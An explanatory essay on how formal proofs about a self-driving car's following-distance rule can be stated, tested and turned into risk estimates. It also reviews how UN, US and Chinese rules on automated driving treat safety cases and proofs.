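A proof about a supervised car holds only under certain conditions, so anyone who reviews the car for approval needs those conditions stated in a way they can test. The table states these conditions for an invented following-distance rule. The rule uses the safe-distance formula from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, and we assume an algorithm set the lead car's braking limit of 8 m/s² from traffic recordings.

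| Entry | Following-distance rule | How a reviewer can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule version | Version 3.2, with the checksum of its file | Compute the checksum of the file in the car |
| Property | The car never runs into the back of the vehicle ahead in its lane | Look for such a collision in which all the conditions below held |
| Permitted inputs | Own speed up to 27 m/s; distance readings within 1 m of the truth, speed readings within 0.5 m/s | Compare the readings with reference instruments on a track |
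| Vehicle model | Straight lane; acceleration of at most 3 m/s²; braking of at least 4 m/s² within 1 second of the distance becoming too short | Brake a fully loaded car with worn tyres |
| Assumptions about others | The vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s² and never reverses; nobody cuts in closer than the safe distance | Measure braking and cut-ins in traffic |
| Operating conditions | Motorways without ice, snow or roadworks, where the sensors can detect a vehicle 150 m ahead | Drive to the edge of these conditions and see whether the car notices |
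| Tool | KeYmaera X, with its version number and the proof file | Run the proof again on another computer |
| Expiry | A new version of the rule or the braking software; five leaders braking above 8 m/s² in a million hours; otherwise 12 months | Check the change log and the fleet's records |

A checksum is a number computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the number. Without one, a reviewer can't tell whether the car uses the rule that the proof covers.

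Filling in the form can expose a problem that isn't visible in the proof alone. To allow for measurement errors, the rule has to add 0.5 m/s to the car's measured speed, subtract 0.5 m/s from the leader's and subtract 1 metre from the measured distance between them. At 30 m/s behind a stationary vehicle, the required distance is then 173 metres. The radar in the study of the learned cruise controller had a range of 150 metres, so a car with that radar couldn't meet the guarantee at that speed. At 27 m/s (about 60 mph), the required distance falls to 146 metres, which is within the radar's range, so the form gives 27 m/s as the speed limit.

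The expiry entry should also take into account how often the company already expects the assumption to fail. A single leader that brakes at 9 m/s² breaks the assumption, but the company may have allowed for one such event per million hours in its risk estimate. If that rate is right, the chance of five or more in a million hours is only about 4 in 1,000. The other expiry conditions follow from the renewal triggers for data drift.

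Unlike the form, the claim that a car is "formally verified safe" leaves out the rule, the kind of collision and the road, so after any crash the company could answer that the proof never covered crashes of that sort. The car in the table could hit a pedestrian or drift into the next lane without violating its guarantee, but a reviewer can see that from the form before approving the car. The 2019 cruise controller can accurately be called "verified", but its form would have to state the assumption that the vehicle ahead on the highway never drops below 22 m/s, and a reviewer would probably ask about traffic jams, where vehicles move more slowly than that.

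### From a conditional proof to a risk estimate

If every condition on the form holds, the car doesn't run into the vehicle ahead, so the risk of such a collision comes from times when a condition fails. The table uses invented figures for the rates of three failures and the chance that each ends in a collision.

| Failure | Times per 100,000 hours | Chance of a collision | Collisions per 100,000 hours |
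|---|---|---|---|
| Perception misses or misplaces the vehicle ahead | 1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| The car leaves its operating conditions unnoticed | 1 | 2% | 0.02 |
| The vehicle ahead brakes harder than 8 m/s² | 0.1 | 20% | 0.02 |
| Total | At most 2.1 | | At most 0.14 |

If these are the only conditions that can fail, the proof is void at most 2.1 times per 100,000 hours, or about once in 47,600 hours. Adding the rates is valid even if the failures are related, because for any events A, B and C

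P(A or B or C) ≤ P(A) + P(B) + P(C)

If fog causes both of the first two failures, so that they always happen together, the proof is void only 1.1 times per 100,000 hours. The sum counts each foggy episode twice, so the estimate is too high, but this overlap can never make it too low. Multiplying rates, as in the earlier example of a camera and a radar, does require the failures to be independent.

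At an average of 60 mph, 2.1 failures per 100,000 hours is 35 per 100 million miles. American drivers cause roughly one death in that distance, so if more than about 1 in 35 of these failures killed someone, the car would cause more deaths per mile from this type of collision alone than human drivers cause from all types combined.

The proof doesn't establish how often its conditions fail, so the rates have to come from data. By the rule of three, a company needs 300,000 hours without a failure to support a rate of 1 in 100,000 with 95 percent confidence, and 3 million hours for 1 in 1,000,000. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 10 hours a day would take 30 days to reach the first total and 300 days to reach the second. Three limits at 95 percent confidence each give only 85 percent confidence that all three are right, because their 5 percent chances of error can add up to 15 percent.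 To reach 95 percent overall, the company needs about 4.1 million hours for the rarest failure instead of 3 million.

Some failures are also hard to count. A car that leaves its operating conditions without detecting that it has doesn't log the event, so people have to find it in other sources, such as weather records or a sample of reviewed drives. If reviewers find only half of the cases, the true rate is twice what they report. Such failures happen in commercial service. Waymo stopped using freeways and issued a recall covering thousands of its robotaxis because some had driven fast through roadworks, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The guarantee in the form excludes roadworks, so it would have been void there.

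The sum also leaves out any failure that is not on the list. This form of guarantee applies only if nobody cuts in closer than the safe distance, which is well over 100 metres at motorway speeds, and drivers often move into shorter spaces. If this happened once every 10 hours, the proof would not apply on 10,000 occasions per 100,000 hours, and the other three failures would add almost nothing to the total. The company therefore needs a separate claim about cut-ins, with its own evidence, before it can use a figure like 2.1 for all motorway driving.

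### Errors in translation, rounding and the verifier

A proof can also be about the wrong thing, because people make mistakes when translating a property into logic, as the GRIT and OGRIT formulas showed, and can make them when translating the verified rule into the car's software. Suppose the program passes the leader's speed to the safe-distance formula in kilometres per hour while everything else is in metres and seconds. For two cars at 30 m/s, the leader's speed becomes 108, its calculated braking distance becomes 729 metres, and the formula returns a safe distance of zero. The proof is still correct, but the car accepts any gap. Working out one case by hand would reveal the mistake, because with the values used earlier and no measurement error the answer should be 111.4 metres.

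Rounding errors are much smaller. Near 111 metres, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about eight millionths of a metre apart, so adding a centimetre to the required distance allows for more than a thousand times that gap. But in a decision tree, even a tiny rounding error can move an input across a threshold and change the answer completely. Engineers can deal with this by proving that the property holds for every input within a small distance of each threshold, whichever of the two answers the tree gives.

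The verifier can itself have bugs. Engineers can check a counterexample by running it on the rules, but they have nothing to run when a solver reports that none exists. Some solvers therefore also produce a proof that a much simpler, independent program can check, and KeYmaera X passes every proof step through a small core for the same reason. Engineers can also plant a fault, such as lowering the car's guaranteed braking from 4 to 3 m/s² in the model while leaving the rule unchanged. The proof should then fail, and if it still succeeds, either the tool or the model is wrong.

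The chance of a bad proof differs from the rates in the risk table because an error in the proof would affect every car. Suppose there is 1 chance in 1,000 that the proof is wrong, and that a wrong proof would mean one collision per 10,000 hours of driving. On average, this adds only 0.01 collisions per 100,000 hours. But if the proof is wrong, a fleet of 1,000 cars each driving 10 hours a day would average one collision a day. Releasing the rules to a few cars first limits the damage.

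### What the UN rules ask for

Two sets of UN rules now cover automated driving. One is a Global Technical Regulation, which the UN's vehicle-standards forum established on 24 June 2026 by a consensus vote of twelve parties, including China, the European Union and the United States, according to session reports on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations (*ADS*, 2026). It doesn't automatically become national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start a process to adopt all or part of it, and to explain why in writing if it finds that it can't.

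The other set is UN Regulation No. 185, which countries can use to approve vehicles and recognise each other's approvals. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to take effect about a month after the vote, but a United Nations (2026) treaty notice dated 30 July still lists No. 185 as a draft. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

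Both require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe. They also require monitoring once the vehicles are in service and a safety management system, the manufacturer's processes for finding and controlling risks. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on these requirements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Existing European Union law on fully automated vehicles similarly supplements tests with documents in which the manufacturer demonstrates that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks.

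NHTSA's list of the Global Technical Regulation's main provisions doesn't include formal proof, and UN News names simulation, track tests and road trials as the ways to demonstrate safety. Neither list is detailed enough to rule out a clause that requires formal proof, but both suggest that it is optional and couldn't replace tests.

A proof fits naturally in the safety case. "The car does not run into the vehicle ahead on motorways" could be one claim, with the proof as evidence for it and measurements as evidence for each condition on the form. *Assessing a Safety Case* (2026) proposes judging the support for each claim separately before judging the whole case, which would help a reviewer notice a strong proof that rests on a poorly measured condition. The overall standard requires the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers can make that comparison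 with the risk estimate but not with a proof, which contains no rates. The draft wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets them choose how to apply the standard and does not presume that any one approach is better.

Paragraph 5.2.1.8.1 of the Global Technical Regulation, in a late amendment summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. The form's entry for the verifier could follow the same pattern, although a verifier isn't a simulator. Paragraph 5.3.1.16 covers how the system responds to failures, including by fallback, so a proof that the fallback is safe might be useful evidence for that paragraph.

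Assessors can also run their own confirmatory tests. A proposed explanation of the UN Regulation, described by GlobalAutoRegs, would let them consider the safety case's claims when choosing scenarios and test inside, at the edge of or outside the operating conditions. For the following-distance rule, an assessor could have the vehicle ahead brake at just under 8 m/s², where the proof predicts no collision, and then at 9 m/s² to see how severe the outcome is when the braking assumption fails.

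Monitoring in service can supply the rates for the risk estimate. The European Commission tested possible warning signs on a US dataset of recorded driving containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Time to collision scored 0.832. Following distance is therefore useful to monitor, but this result doesn't establish which distance is safe.

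The rules are still changing. A British paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lists requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no specific provision for assessment, so a manufacturer might prove that it meets one and find that the assessor has no agreed way to judge the proof. The forum could adopt guidance on both sets of rules in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

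Regulators also disagree about updates. One UN document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs treats a retrained system as a new version that must be verified and assessed again. A Dutch proposal would regulate the manufacturer's AI processes instead of requiring approval for each model update. The version and expiry entries on the form would then matter even more, because no approval would mark when the software changed.

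### The United States and China

The United States voted for the Global Technical Regulation, but its own rulemaking is heading towards tests. In a July 2026 Bloomberg interview carried by Claims Journal, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency plans to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and tests to measure them. He wants a standard under which a manufacturer "can know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". Officials aim to finish before the end of President Trump's term.

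Under such a standard, a proof could help a manufacturer predict that its car will pass, but approval would depend on the test result. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, with comments open until July 2027. The proposed chapters include safety cases and verification, so a proof might have a clearer role there, though without legal force. The agency is also removing requirements written for human drivers. It has proposed dropping the mandate for manual brake pedals in driverless vehicles, and in January it asked for comments on standards that may no longer serve a safety purpose, as Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports.

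China already has a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026. It was published on 30 July 2026 and applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It covers Level 3 systems, which may ask a human to take over, and Level 4 systems, which drive without human input in designated environments. Both kinds of system must be as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver, according to China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026). China told the UN working group that its rules build on the draft Global Technical Regulation and add more detailed provisions.

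A single proof may cover only a small part of one of these provisions. For example, if the human in a Level 3 car doesn't take over, the car must perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre. It must be able to change lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic, or within its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The following-distance proof assumes a straight lane, so it could support the claim that the car doesn't hit the vehicle ahead while braking in its lane. The lane change and the choice of stopping place would need other evidence.

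### Whether proof is worth the effort

A proof can cover events that are too rare to test by ordinary driving. Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes at between 7 and 8 m/s² once in every 100,000 hours. By the rule of three, a company would need 3,000 such events without a collision to show that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them. That would take 300 million hours of driving, or 82 years for the fleet of 1,000 cars. Engineers could stage 3,000 such events on a track, but only at the speeds and distances they chose, whereas the proof covers all speeds and distances. Engineers must also write down their assumptions to construct the proof, which they don't have to do to accumulate miles without incident.

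The opposing argument is that proof draws attention to whatever is easy to formalise. Following another car in a straight lane can be described with a few variables and a formula from school physics, but there is no such simple formula for "drive sensibly around an accident scene". Recent problems with driverless cars in the United States support this objection. Waymo's cars have driven through construction zones and repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, and Morrison has asked companies to stop their cars from interfering with first responders. A perfect proof about following distance would have prevented none of this. If running into the vehicle ahead accounted for 5 percent of the harm a car was expected to cause, the proof could remove at most that 5 percent.

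We think the objection is a good reason to choose proofs by how much harm they could prevent, but not a reason to avoid them. The hazard register and the risk estimate can guide that choice. In the invented figures above, perception failures cause 0.1 of the 0.14 collisions per 100,000 hours, and leaders that brake too hard cause 0.02. Extending the proof to leaders that brake at 9 m/s² would therefore prevent at most a seventh of these collisions, so the engineers would do better to work on the sensors.
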